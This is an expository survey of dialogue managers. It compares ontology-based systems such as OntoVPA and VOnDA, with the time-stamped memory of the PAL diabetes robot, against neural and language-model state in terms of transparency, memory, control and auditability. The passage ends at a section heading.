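# Ontology-Based and Neural Dialogue Managers: Transparency, Memory and Control of Conversation State

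## Dialogue managers and the state they keep

A dialogue manager is the part of a conversational system that keeps a record of the conversation and chooses what the system does next. Phone assistants, airline booking lines, customer-service bots and robots that talk with people all have one. Some developers write the record as explicit facts and the decisions as rules. Others train a neural network to do both jobs, and many recent systems give a large language model the running text of the conversation at every turn. The choice matters to anyone who wants to inspect such a system halfway through a conversation, find out what it has stored about a user, or make sure in advance that it will never do a certain thing.

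### One turn

A system that helps people complete a task, such as finding a restaurant, runs through roughly the same loop each time the user speaks or types. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), a survey of the field, divides this loop into four modules. Language understanding identifies what the user wants and extracts the details. A state tracker adds these to a record of the conversation. A policy chooses an action based on the record, and language generation puts that action into words. The state tracker and the policy together form the dialogue manager.

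In symbols, if $u_t$ is what the user has just said, $s_t$ the state and $a_t$ the system's action, then

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

where $f$ is the update and $\pi$ the policy. Dialogue managers differ mainly in what $s$ consists of, and in whether a person wrote $f$ and $\pi$ or a network learned them.

The dialogue state $s$ is whatever the system carries from earlier turns that can affect its next action. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), defines it more narrowly as the details the user has supplied so far, plus the user's latest move (a question, a confirmation, a correction). The narrower definition suits systems that keep these details in a table, but it would miss most of what can affect a neural network's next action.

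A policy maps the state to the next action, and it can be very simple. Early commercial systems asked questions until no detail was missing, then queried a database and read out the result. Jurafsky and Martin also describe a more careful policy for spoken input, which a system may recognise incorrectly. It sets three thresholds on the speech recogniser's confidence. Below the lowest, the system replies that it did not understand. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks whether it heard correctly. Between the middle and the highest, it includes the detail in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"), and above the highest it doesn't confirm at all. Anyone who knows the three thresholds can work out beforehand how the policy will act at a given confidence level.

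The language-understanding step identifies the intent, which is the kind of request the user is making, and the slots, which are the parameters that the request needs. In "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday", the intent is to see flights, and the slots are the origin, the destination, the day and the time of day.

Jurafsky and Martin note that "domain ontology" sometimes means only the full set of slots a system handles, grouped by task. In the stricter sense, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes, properties and the logical relations between them, from which software can draw inferences. *Widening the Dialogue Workflow Modeling Bottleneck in Ontology-Based Personal Assistants* (Wessel, Kalns et al., 2020) gives the example of a restaurant assistant whose vocabulary defines a class of request, FindRestaurantIntent, with a required location slot and an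 optional cuisine slot. The location has to be a City, and ChineseCuisine is a subclass of Cuisine.

The vocabulary is in place before the first user arrives and doesn't describe any particular conversation. The dialogue manager uses it to record what each user asks for as a collection of facts, which logicians call an ABox. For example, one fact might be that the current request is a FindRestaurantIntent, and another that its location is Palo Alto. The vocabulary and the facts can be stored in the same database, as they are in VOnDA, a framework for social robots and similar systems (Kiefer, Welker and Biwer, 2019). But a developer who changes a class definition changes every future conversation, while a new fact concerns only one user.

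### One exchange, stored three ways

The restaurant example begins with a user looking for a restaurant. The system asks "In what city?", and the user answers "In Palo Alto." That answer alone doesn't request anything. The system can use it only if it has kept some information from the earlier messages, and what it keeps depends on its design.

In OntoVPA, the framework that Wessel and colleagues built at the research institute SRI International, facts survive. The opening message creates a new FindRestaurantIntent with empty slots. A general-purpose rule compares this request with its class definition, finds that the required location is missing and triggers the question. When the answer comes, the software matches the words "Palo Alto" to a known City, and another rule establishes that a City is just what the open slot accepts. It fills the slot. A further rule marks the request as complete,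 which sets off the rule that looks up restaurants. By then the store holds something like this (the labels for individual items are invented):

```
request1   is a                     FindRestaurantIntent
request1   location                 PaloAlto
PaloAlto   is a                     City
turn1      computedSystemResponse   question1
turn2      previousUserStep         turn1
```

Each line is an arrow between two points, so the whole forms a graph. A person who knows the vocabulary can read it.

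A recurrent network, which processes a conversation one step at a time, would store the same exchange as a list of numbers. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, built a dialogue manager around such a network, with 128 hidden units in the version for restaurants. After the request for a restaurant, the list might begin 0.21, −0.64, 0.08. When "In Palo Alto" arrives, the network combines the old list with features of the new message to compute a new one, which might begin −0.37, 0.52, 0.90. (These values are made up, but real ones would be no more informative.) No single number stands for the city. If the numbers encode that a question about the city was pending, they do so jointly, and without special analysis a person could only infer this from what the system does next. Ordinary code alongside the network usually kept a separate, readable record of names and places.

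With a language model, the conversation itself can be the only state kept between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full history with every request. To get a reply to "In Palo Alto", the program sends all three messages, and the model can connect the answer to the question because both are in the text. The developer can also change the history, since the interface accepts earlier replies that Claude never produced.

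A transcript is usually the most readable kind of state, but the visible text may be only part of what carries over. OpenAI also treats each request as independent by default, and its interface returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The developer cannot read this reasoning, but can store it and send it back with the next request. Some models can then draw on their reasoning from earlier turns, which makes it part of the dialogue state.

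### From state machines to language models

Programmers wrote the earliest dialogue managers by hand. The travel-planning system GUS introduced slots in 1977, and according to Jurafsky and Martin, its design dominated the industry for over 30 years and reached phones with assistants like Apple's Siri around 2010. A common form of dialogue manager was the finite-state machine, a diagram of every point the conversation can reach, with arrows for the permitted moves. Its state is just the current point in the diagram, which only implies what the user has said. In 2000 Larsson and Traum, in *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit*, proposed storing that information explicitly in an "information state", which has separate parts for shared beliefs, open questions, plans and so on, and is changed by update rules. When the system asks which city, one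 rule puts the question on a stack of questions under discussion, and when the user answers, another takes it off and adds the answer to the shared beliefs. Larsson and Traum argued from the design, without measuring it, that rules of this kind represent a system's behaviour more transparently than most procedural programs do.

Around the same time, researchers began to learn policies from rewards. Probabilistic managers soon kept a probability for each reading of what the user wanted (70 percent Austin, 30 percent Boston) instead of settling on one. Jurafsky and Martin describe their use on small slot-filling tasks. Kiefer and colleagues say that one reason to choose rules instead is that probabilistic managers scale poorly as facts about the user accumulate. According to the history in *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025), neural systems trained on whole dialogues followed in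 the late 2010s, and then came large language models, which needed little training data for each new task. Older designs are still in use. The survey *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the pipeline of separate modules as widely used, alongside newer systems made only of end-to-end components. Maraev, Berman and Larsson returned to the information state to gain control in *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs* (2025). They propose letting a language model draft task plans beforehand and interpret what users write, while update rules run the conversation.

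### Readable, faithful, controllable, auditable

People often use "transparent" to mean several different virtues. A system can have any of them without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

The simplest distinction is whether the state is inspectable, meaning that a person can read and understand it without special analysis. The graph of facts is inspectable, as is the transcript apart from any encrypted portion, but the list of 128 numbers is not.

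A readable record is useful as an explanation only if the system acts on it. A record is faithful when it matches what the system's actions depend on. One way to test this is to edit the record, leave everything else alone and see whether the action changes. In OntoVPA, changing the city in the stored facts should change where the system searches, because the rule that recommends restaurants takes the city from those facts.

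Language-model task bots are less clear-cut. The kind that *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes writes out its own dialogue state as text, which for the exchange above might be "Restaurant {city = Palo Alto}". It uses that text to query a database, then predicts an action, then a reply. With $H$ for the conversation so far, $S$ for the written state, $D$ for the database results, $A$ for the action and $R$ for the reply, the model learns

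$$p(S \mid H), \qquad p(A \mid H, S, D), \qquad p(R \mid H, S, D, A)$$

The history $H$ appears in every term. The written state $S$ determines the database query, but the model can still choose its action based on something in the history that $S$ omits. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own system. They write that its policy is "not strictly dependent" on the code that tracks names and places, and they built one version without such a tracker.

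A dialogue manager's record can faithfully show what the system acted on and still be wrong about what the user said. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks for an appointment at 10:30 and a system that extracts 11:30. If the system then books 11:30, it has acted exactly on its record. A user who is shown the record can at least see the mistake.

How long the state lasts often depends on a technical default. As a trial feature, Anthropic can hold a conversation on its own servers so that the developer need not resend it. That copy expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of last use. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the developer switches this off, but the limit does not apply to conversations that the developer stores as lasting objects. A record can also lose information during a conversation. In the restaurant experiments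 of Williams and colleagues, when a user said "cheap" and later "expensive", the code's table kept only "expensive", whereas VOnDA's database timestamps its entries and so keeps every change. A system has long-term memory when it keeps information from one conversation for use in later ones.

Controllability is how far a developer or user can determine in advance what the system will and will not do. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) shows that a readable state does not guarantee it. The researchers gave a language model a procurement project with instructions to carry out each step once, and showed it an accurate checklist at every turn. One step, obtaining an insurance certificate, was already finished when the user mentioned it again with a new work-order number but no instruction to redo it. The model replied that the step was "already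 marked DONE in the checklist", then booked it a second time. This was not an isolated failure, since the same model completed only 55 percent of episodes without an error when shown the checklist.

Williams and colleagues use a network that gives each possible action a probability. Developers can then apply a mask, a row of ones and zeros that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. Suppose the user has asked for a restaurant without naming a city, and the network gives 0.7 to recommending a place, 0.2 to asking for the city and 0.1 to saying goodbye. The developer's code forbids recommendations while the city is unknown, so the 0.7 becomes zero, the other two rescale to about 0.67 and 0.33, and the system asks for the city. Developers can enforce this rule every time without understanding the network's internals, because the code blocks the action whatever the model outputs.

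The code must check the readable table beside the network to determine whether the city is missing, so a conditional prohibition works only for conditions that a developer can state and the software can check. Forcing an action is harder still. The mask can do it when there is a short, fixed list of actions, by ruling out all but one. A language model that writes free text has no such list, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot make the model take one.

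Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can later reconstruct what the system did, on what information and under which rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, treat it as a property of the system and separate it from accountability, the goal of establishing whether the system complied and who was responsible. Their auditor has to find out what happened, in what context, whether it broke a policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy, but these tasks do not include reading the network's numbers. If the masked system above logged each action together with the mask in force, an auditor could confirm that the system never recommended a restaurant before it had a city.

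A system's state can be perfectly readable while it runs but unavailable to an auditor later, because the system overwrites it or discards it when the conversation ends. Even a long log may omit a detail the auditor needs. Suppose a restaurant assistant may book a table only after the user agrees, and its log records every booking but has no field for the user's agreement. Nian and colleagues would call compliance in that case undecidable, which is different from a violation. The assistant may have obtained agreement before every booking, but more log entries of the same kind would not show whether it did.

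## OntoVPA: a conversation stored as facts under an ontology

SRI International built OntoVPA for assistants that need several turns to finish a job, such as booking a business trip with a flight, a hotel and a car. Wessel, Acharya and colleagues presented it in 2017 in *An Ontology-Based Dialogue Management System for Virtual Personal Assistants*. They complained that rules in the commercial platforms of the time could usually access only the slots of the current request. Developers who needed information from earlier turns had to write their own code to track it, using data structures they could rarely reuse in the next project. In OntoVPA, every rule can access the whole conversation history and everything the ontology contains about the domain.

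Wessel and colleagues trace much of the idea to Milward and Beveridge, who in 2003 described an ontology-based system for controlling a home, to which people could add new devices. Other early systems used an ontology only to store knowledge about the domain. Beveridge and Fox built one that advised doctors on breast cancer screening, in which separate XML code handled the flow of the conversation, according to *Conceiving an application ontology to model patient human papillomavirus vaccine counseling* (Amith, Roberts and Tao, 2019). OwlSpeak, from 2010, by contrast, had a "spoken dialogue ontology" for each domain, which contained things to say and states to be in, and it could switch between related tasks, according to *A task ontology model for domain independent dialogue management* (Liu, 2012). But it did not use ontology-based rules to compute its replies. Wessel and colleagues believed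 that OntoVPA was the first commercially available system to use ontologies and reasoning for the domain, the record of the conversation and the replies.

### From words to facts to a reply

Suppose a user asks OntoVPA's demonstration assistant, which finds places nearby, "Is there a Chinese Restaurant in Menlo Park?" Speech recognition turns the question into text, and a statistical classifier assigns the text to one of the ontology's intent classes, FindPOIIntent, a request to find a point of interest. A slot filler then uses the parsed sentence to create a blank ChineseRestaurant and put MenloPark in its inCity slot. The slot accepts MenloPark because it takes only cities and the ontology lists MenloPark as a City. The program adds the resulting structure to the record of the conversation, and the rule engine runs next.

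The developers write the ontology in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard for defining classes and properties and stating logical axioms about them. For the rules they use an extended form of SPARQL, the standard query language for data stored as graphs. An ordinary query looks for a pattern and returns whatever matches. One form of it, CONSTRUCT, adds new facts wherever the pattern matches, so it can serve as an if-then rule. The simplest rule answers a greeting, and in slightly plainer notation than SPARQL's it looks like this:

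```
IF    ?i   is the      current user intent
      ?i   is a        GreetingIntent
      ?i   has reply   ?o
THEN  ?o   is the      current system step
```

The items with question marks are variables. When the user says hello, ?i matches the new intent and ?o matches a greeting that the developer stored in the ontology. The rule then marks that greeting as the current system step, which makes it the reply. Other rules fill in templates with values from the record or run Java code, for example to query an outside database. Some rules fire whenever their pattern matches, while others fire only when another rule calls them. If several match at once, the engine uses their priorities and a set of exceptions to choose among them.

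The search for restaurants is also a rule, and a rather general one. It treats the blank ChineseRestaurant in Menlo Park as an example of what the user wants. A candidate $c$ from the database matches the example $q$ if it belongs to the same class and has every property value that the example has:

$$\forall P\,\forall z:\; P(q,z) \Rightarrow P(c,z)$$

Here $P$ ranges over properties such as inCity, and $z$ over their values. SPARQL has no direct way to write "for every property", so the rule uses a double negative. It accepts a candidate if the example has no property value that the candidate lacks. Extra properties of the candidate, such as a street address, do not affect the match. The rule does not mention restaurants, so it also works for libraries and car parks.

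### The nine-turn example

Wessel and colleagues illustrate the system with a nine-turn conversation that opens with the assistant's greeting. The user first asks for the Chinese restaurant, but the search finds nothing. The assistant offers to look for something similar and, at the same time, stores what each possible answer will lead to. A "yes" will start a more general search with the same details, and a "no" will take the conversation back to the greeting. A developer could see both outcomes in the record before the user replied.

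The user says "Okay!", and the more general search ranks places by how close their classes are in the hierarchy. JapaneseRestaurant and ChineseRestaurant are both direct subclasses of AsianRestaurant, but SteakHouse is not, so a steakhouse counts as less similar. The assistant suggests Gombei, a Japanese restaurant 0.34 miles away.

Next the user asks to see "it" on a map. The slot filler creates a blank point of interest labeled as an "it". A rule for that label searches back through the record for the most recent item of a suitable type, which is Gombei. The assistant then states its guess aloud ("I am assuming with 'it' you are referring to Gombei Japanese Restaurant"), so the user can object if they meant something else.

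The user then asks about a library close to "the asian restaurant". Nobody has used that phrase before, and the record lists Gombei as a JapaneseRestaurant. But the ontology defines every JapaneseRestaurant as an AsianRestaurant, and the rules can use inferred facts as well as stored ones, so Gombei fits the description. The rule doesn't need a list of phrases people might use for Gombei, as long as the class hierarchy is correct.

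The user now asks for a pizzeria in Menlo Park, the assistant suggests Applewood Pizzeria, and the user replies "In Palo Alto". In the earlier restaurant example, those words answered a question and filled an empty slot, but here the assistant has asked nothing and the slot already holds a city. The parser (the classifier and slot filler together) cannot distinguish the two situations because it has no access to the conversation record. It stores the words as ArbitraryUserInput, a class for messages that make sense only in context, with PaloAlto attached. A rule then checks the previous step and, because that step was a search with a city in it, treats the new message as a change to that search. It replaces MenloPark with PaloAlto and runs the search again, and the assistant suggests Olive Garden.

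The record now contains two pizzerias, and the ontology defines PizzaPlace and Pizzeria as equivalent, so the user's next question, about parking near "the pizza place", is ambiguous. The assistant asks "Do you mean Olive Garden?" The user says no, which leaves Applewood, and the assistant reports that Applewood has a parking lot. Asking the user is one of several strategies for such cases. The strategies are general rules, which a developer can switch on and off or change without reprogramming the rest of the system.

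A dialogue manager may not need a complete history to resolve a phrase like "the pizza place". *An Ontology-Based Dialogue Management System for Banking and Finance Dialogue Systems* (Altinok, 2018) describes German-language chatbots with a much smaller memory, which consists mainly of four pointers into an ontology of 76 classes. The pointers mark the kind of product under discussion, the specific product, the attribute the user asked about and the value last looked up. After the bot has offered a Mastercard, it takes the question "Was kostet die?" ("What does that cost?") to refer to the card. It also links a question about whether online purchase is possible to the card, even though the question contains no pronoun, because the ontology connects purchasing channels to the card. A person can read four pointers at a glance, but they record the current state of the conversation and much less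 of its history.

### A missing value that OWL does not notice

Before OntoVPA acts on a request, it has to check that no required detail is missing, which is awkward to do in OWL.

Most databases work on a closed-world assumption, under which the software treats any fact missing from the database as false. OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which an unstated fact is unknown. Suppose an ontology contains the statement that every person has a mother, and the data include Anna but not her mother. A reasoner (the program that draws inferences from an ontology) concludes that Anna has an unidentified mother and reports no error.

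The same thing happens to an incomplete request. The natural way to say in OWL that a search must have something to search for is the axiom

$$\forall x:\; \mathrm{FindPOIIntent}(x) \Rightarrow \exists y:\; \mathrm{dialogueEntity}(x,y)$$

where dialogueEntity is the slot for the thing the user wants. Now suppose the record contains only the fact FindPOIIntent(userIntent1), with the slot empty. The reasoner infers that some entity exists, and the data are consistent with the axiom. No alarm goes off, although the assistant has no idea what to look for.

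Wessel and colleagues solve this with a convention. When an axiom of this "there exists" form applies to a step in the dialogue, OntoVPA reads it more strictly than OWL does, as a demand that the value be explicitly present, whether the user gave it or a rule worked it out from context. For optional slots they use a different form:

$$\forall x:\; \mathrm{POI}(x) \Rightarrow \forall y:\,\big(\mathrm{inCity}(x,y) \Rightarrow \mathrm{City}(y)\big)$$

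This means that if a place has a city, that city must be a City. A place with no city also satisfies this condition, so the user can ask for a library near the Asian restaurant without naming a town. The general-purpose rule that produced the question "In what city?" in the restaurant example depends on this distinction. A developer who adds a new kind of request only has to define its slots, and the rule then generates the questions about missing ones.

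The fix makes the ontology slightly harder to read. OntoVPA now interprets an axiom on a dialogue step more strictly than standard OWL tools do, so someone who opens the ontology in an ordinary editor has to know the convention to understand what the assistant will require. Today a developer could keep the two meanings apart by using SHACL, a separate language for stating conditions that a graph of facts must meet. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* includes a condition that sets the minimum number of values for a property, and a minimum of one makes a slot required.

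### What the record reveals

Wessel and colleagues write that because the dialogue history is recorded in explicit, standardised symbols, people can inspect it, visualise it with existing OWL tools, share it, save it and resume from it. Their claim about transparency does not extend to the rules.

The claim is reasonable for the history. A developer who wonders why the assistant asked "Do you mean Olive Garden?" can find two items of class Pizzeria in the graph and see that the rule for "the" needs a single match. The record is also faithful, since the rules act on it. Saved records can serve as long-term memory too. ChatPal, a companion for lonely elderly people that SRI later built on OntoVPA, stores what it learns about a user's hobbies and relationships as readable facts and draws on them in later sessions.

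The graph still omits some information. When "In Palo Alto" replaces the city in the earlier request, that request no longer shows that the user first asked about Menlo Park. A reader could still guess this from the presence of Applewood Pizzeria, but VOnDA, which time-stamps its entries, would keep the old value. When a rule calls Java code or an outside database, the graph contains only part of the reason for the reply.

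A more serious problem arises before anything is stored in the graph. The rules can work correctly on a record that is wrong about what the user said, as with the appointment that a system took down as 11:30 instead of 10:30. The ontology can catch some of these errors, since a restaurant can't go into a slot for cities, but a misheard city gets through because Palo Alto fits that slot as well as Menlo Park. The record contains the classifier's decision, while the reasons for it remain in a statistical model. A reader would need the original recording, or at least the user's words, to notice the mistake.

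Other ontology-based systems have the same weak point. *Conversational ontology operator* (Amith, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an engine for counselling patients about the HPV vaccine, which tracks its place in the conversation with a true-or-false flag on each utterance in an OWL ontology. These flags are very easy to read, but to decide which one to set after the user speaks, the engine compares the transcribed words with stored example phrases by string similarity. Amith and colleagues tested the question-answering part on 53 questions from earlier trials with people, leaving in possible transcription errors because a live system would have to handle them. Zhang and colleagues have measured how a wrong explicit state affects the later actions of language-model agents.

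By 2020 OntoVPA let developers work without the statistical classifier, partly because training one is expensive. Wessel and colleagues describe how developers can instead write patterns over terms in the ontology. For example, a pattern made up of a negation, an amplifier and a positive description matches "not very good" and "not so well". Anyone can see why such a pattern matched, but someone has to think of it first, and users phrase things in ways that nobody anticipated.

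### Rules that are easier to read than to predict

Each rule is a few lines long, and someone who knows SPARQL can work out what it does. Predicting what the assistant will say next is harder, because that depends on all the rules that match and on which of them takes precedence.

Suppose the user in the parking example had answered "Do you mean Olive Garden?" with "In Palo Alto". Olive Garden is in Palo Alto, so the user may mean "yes, that one", or may want parking in Palo Alto wherever the restaurant is. OntoVPA has a rule that treats a bare city as a change to the previous request, and it has rules for settling which item a phrase refers to. The descriptions of the individual rules seem to allow either reading. To find out which one the assistant would use, a developer would have to collect every rule whose pattern fits and compare their priorities and exceptions, or run the exchange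 and see the result.

It is hard to say how serious this problem becomes in a large system. Writing ChatPal's conversations directly as rules would have taken 291 rules, which form 42,195 possible pairs. Most of those pairs could never compete, because a typical workflow rule applies only after one particular kind of system step. But the general rules for pronouns, corrections and missing slots can apply almost anywhere. Wessel and colleagues did not test how well developers can predict what a set of OntoVPA rules will do, so this concern is inferred from the system's structure.

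### What it costs to write the rules

OntoVPA's general rules can be reused across assistants, but each workflow needs its own rules. A workflow can be drawn as a diagram like that of a finite-state machine, with a node for each thing the assistant can say or do. In the original system, each arrow between nodes needs a rule. For example, if the assistant last asked for a city and the user has just named one, a rule creates a new system step that suggests a restaurant. The number of rules is therefore roughly the number of nodes times the average number of arrows leaving each. A non-trivial assistant soon needs a hundred or more, and much of every rule is the same boilerplate for finding the current step and marking the next one.

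Wessel and colleagues, who had built five assistants with OntoVPA by 2020, report from experience that this work can easily take more than 70 percent of the total effort. They estimate that each rule takes an expert about an hour and a half.

They first stored the workflow diagram itself as facts, in the same graph as the conversation, and let a fixed set of SPARQL rules interpret it, so that a developer no longer writes a rule for every arrow. But a diagram of a hundred nodes can need a few thousand facts. So they added a small specification language in which a developer describes each node in a few lines, and a compiler produces the facts.

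Medic is a prototype that guides a medic through procedures from a standard handbook. At one node in its workflow, the system asks where a patient is bleeding. The node's description specifies that the system accepts any answer that falls under the class BodyPart, saves it as the location of the haemorrhage, and follows one branch for a limb and another for the head or neck. The ontology again reduces the work, because the developer doesn't have to list every limb.

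The compiler also draws the diagram, so that customers who can't read SPARQL can check the workflow. They can follow the arrows leaving a node to see what may come next, which partly addresses the prediction problem. To keep the assistant from feeling like a telephone menu, a developer can also give a node a trigger, which lets the conversation jump there from elsewhere, and can specify that it should return afterwards to where it left off. These jumps have no arrows, so a reader who relies on the diagram will miss some of the moves the assistant can make.

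Wessel and colleagues give figures for two projects:

| | ChatPal | Medic |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the workflow | 109 | 29 |
| Rules that developers did not have to write | 291 | 26 |
| Facts that the compiler generated | 2,520 | 374 |
| Estimated hours with hand-written rules | 436.5 | 39 |
| Hours with the new language | 74 (estimated) | about 20 |
| Saving | 83% | 49% |

Only one number in the bottom three rows comes from a project's actual hours. Medic's workflow took about 20 hours, or 0.68 hours per node. The hours for hand-written rules are the number of rules multiplied by 1.5. For ChatPal, the hours with the new language are Medic's rate applied to ChatPal's 109 nodes. With $N$ nodes and $R$ rules, the saving in both cases is thus

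$$1 - \frac{0.68\,N}{1.5\,R}$$

and the two projects differ only in the ratio of rules to nodes. A node in ChatPal stands in for 2.7 rules on average, and a node in Medic for 0.9. The formula counts this entirely in ChatPal's favour, as if a node with three times as many connections took no longer to write. It probably did take longer. If ChatPal's nodes took twice as long as Medic's, the saving would be 66 percent, and it would disappear altogether only at about four hours per node. So the language very likely saved a good deal of work on ChatPal, though 83 percent is an extrapolation and may well be too high.

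The percentages also apply only to the workflow. If the workflow is 70 percent of a project, savings of 83 and 49 percent would shorten the whole project by about 58 and 34 percent. In *An Ontology-Based Dialogue Management Framework for Virtual Personal Assistants in Common Lisp*, Wessel (2022) again supports the language with effort figures from two projects.

All these savings are relative to an older way of using OntoVPA. Neither the 2017 paper on the system nor the 2020 paper on the new language compares it with a learned dialogue manager, on cost or on how often it responds correctly. By 2017 SRI had supplied OntoVPA to four customers, for uses from beauty advice to a conversational system for cars. Wessel and colleagues reported that development had become much faster than in SRI's earlier projects, but gave no numbers. They were also considering the Dialog State Tracking Challenge,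 a series of competitions in which different kinds of system keep track of the same conversations. Altinok's banking chatbots had no success metrics yet either. A developer choosing between the two approaches would want to compare the 436 hours of rule-writing that ChatPal might have needed with the hours it takes to collect and label enough conversations to train a network for the same job, as well as the number of mistakes each system makes.

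## VOnDA: time-stamped memory for a robot that supports diabetic children

The European project PAL built a robot companion for children with type 1 diabetes. Its developers could not count on having enough conversations to train a neural network. Collecting data from patients raises more ethical problems than collecting restaurant requests. So they wrote the robot's dialogue manager as rules, using VOnDA, a framework from the German Research Center for AI. Like OntoVPA, VOnDA stores the conversation as facts under an ontology, but it also attaches a time to every fact.

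Children met the robot, a small humanoid called NAO, at a hospital or a diabetes camp. At home they used a tablet app with an animated copy that shared the robot's memory. The app had quizzes and other games about diabetes, and a diary for food, activities and blood sugar.

Kiefer and colleagues chose rules partly because data was scarce. They also wanted tight control over the robot's decisions, because some mistakes would be unacceptable. Kaptein, Kiefer and colleagues (2021) describe the finished robot in *A Cloud-based Robot System for Long-term Interaction* and write that the results of pure machine learning would "never be fully predictable". Written knowledge is also easier to change. For example, hospitals differ on what counts as a good blood sugar level, and a developer can change that one fact without retraining a model.

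The robot also had to learn about a child over months, which was a problem for probabilistic managers because they scale poorly. Twenty yes-or-no facts already combine in more than a million ways. Kiefer and colleagues worried that common situations would outweigh unusual ones in such a manager's estimates, and with a diabetic child an unusual situation may matter most.

### Facts with a time attached

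A fact in OntoVPA's graph has three parts: a thing, a property and a value. VOnDA's database allows longer facts, and PAL's have five parts. Krieger, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *The Federated Ontology of the PAL Project*, give the example of a girl called Lisa, whose blood sugar appears in the store roughly like this:

```
true   labValue22   bloodSugar   9.0 mmol/L    5544
true   labValue33   bloodSugar   165.6 mg/dL   5577
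```

The last number is the time, which the real system counts in milliseconds or nanoseconds since the start of 1970. The second reading is a much larger number than the first because it is in a different unit, and it converts to about 9.2 mmol/L. The store keeps the unit with each number, so a program can tell the two units apart. A query for the latest value of each property returns the second blood sugar reading and Lisa's height from the earlier visit, which nobody has measured since.

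The word "true" at the start of each line lets the system withdraw a fact without erasing it. To withdraw one, the program adds a second statement that begins with "false" and has a later time. The store held a fact $F$ at time $t$ if someone had entered it by then and nobody had withdrawn it in between:

$$\text{held}(F,t) \iff \exists\, t_1 \le t:\; \text{true}(F)@t_1 \;\wedge\; \neg\exists\, t_2:\; \big(t_1 < t_2 \le t \,\wedge\, \text{false}(F)@t_2\big)$$

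Database researchers call this transaction time, the period during which a database holds a fact. They distinguish it from valid time, the period during which the fact is true in the world. VOnDA's database can attach either kind of time to a fact, and PAL uses transaction time.

### Correcting a glucose value

Suppose Lisa measures her blood sugar at 8:00 and the meter shows 9.0. At 8:05 she types 19.0 into the diary by mistake. PAL advises children to talk to their parents when a value is alarmingly high or low, so at 8:06 the avatar tells her to do that. At 12:30 she notices the mistake and corrects it. In PAL's notation, the store then contains:

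```
true    labValue41   bloodSugar   19.0 mmol/L   08:05
false   labValue41   bloodSugar   19.0 mmol/L   12:30
true    labValue41   bloodSugar   9.0 mmol/L    12:30
```

Her doctor may later ask what her blood sugar was that morning, and someone reviewing the robot may ask why it alarmed her. Answering these questions requires different timestamps. The table compares a store like PAL's with one that records only valid time and replaces wrong values, and with one that records both kinds of timestamp.

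| Question | Transaction time only | Valid time only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which value did the system hold when it warned Lisa at 8:06? | 19.0 | Unknown, since 9.0 has replaced it | 19.0 |
| What was her blood sugar at 8:00? | Unknown, since the times are those of typing | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| At noon, what did the system have down for 8:00? | 19.0, but with no link to 8:00 | Unknown | 19.0 |

If the record kept only valid time, it would show a harmless 9.0 at 8:00 and then an alarm, so the warning would look like a malfunction. PAL's choice avoids this. Its weakness is the middle row, but a developer could fix that by storing the time of measurement as an ordinary property of the reading. In Krieger and colleagues' example, one number is both the time of measurement and the time of entry. This is reasonable when a nurse types in values during an examination, but less so when a child fills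 in the day's diary at bedtime.

The history also depends on how people correct mistakes. If a program adds 9.0 without withdrawing 19.0, a rule detects that a property which should have one value now has two. It marks both as inconsistent from 12:30 on, without choosing between them. Krieger and colleagues also allow a developer to delete a wrong entry. The deletion also removes any conclusions the system has drawn since the entry was added, and the rules run again. The store is then free of the error, but nobody can use it to find out why the avatar warned Lisa.

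The backup file has a similar gap. It contains only what people and programs entered, because the rules can derive the rest again. An auditor who wanted to know what the robot concluded on a given day would therefore also need that day's rules.

### The same two clocks in language-model agents

Both kinds of time have been part of the SQL database standard since 2011, although most applications make little use of them, according to *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026). They have recently become popular in memory systems for language-model agents. The system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) gives each fact four timestamps, for when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system learned it and when the system retracted it. A single date on each memory gives less information, as *Time and Space* (2026) points out about an earlier design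 that stamped every observation but did not record how long a fact remained valid.

In conversation, people often give dates relative to the day they are speaking, a difficulty that a diary form mostly avoids. If a child says on Tuesday that she felt shaky "last Friday", the system has to work out the date of the event from the date of the remark. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes TReMu, a system that does this and files events under the inferred date.

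In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured how often a model gives outdated answers without such bookkeeping. A common kind of agent memory stores notes as text and retrieves those most similar to a question. If it has stored "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a change, "the service runs on port 8080", a question about the port retrieves both notes, with nothing to indicate which is newer. When Yadav required the model to answer, it gave the outdated value in 15 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the test. With MemStrata, Yadav's own product, it did so in 0 to 3 percent. When a new fact has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different value, MemStrata retires the old fact and keeps it with its dates.

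A similarity threshold would not have solved the problem. In Yadav's sample, contradictory notes were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.81) than restatements were (0.80), because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

The size of the gap probably depends on the test. Each of the four tests had only 20 to 30 pairs of facts, written from templates in which a single value changed, and Yadav removed every textual clue to their order. None of the eight set-ups that Yadav compared printed a date beside each note, which might have helped the model a good deal. MemStrata's rule treats the latest entry as correct. If Lisa had first typed the correct value, 9.0, and then mistakenly changed it to 19.0, the rule would have retired the correct value.

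### What the robot brings up, and what it can forget

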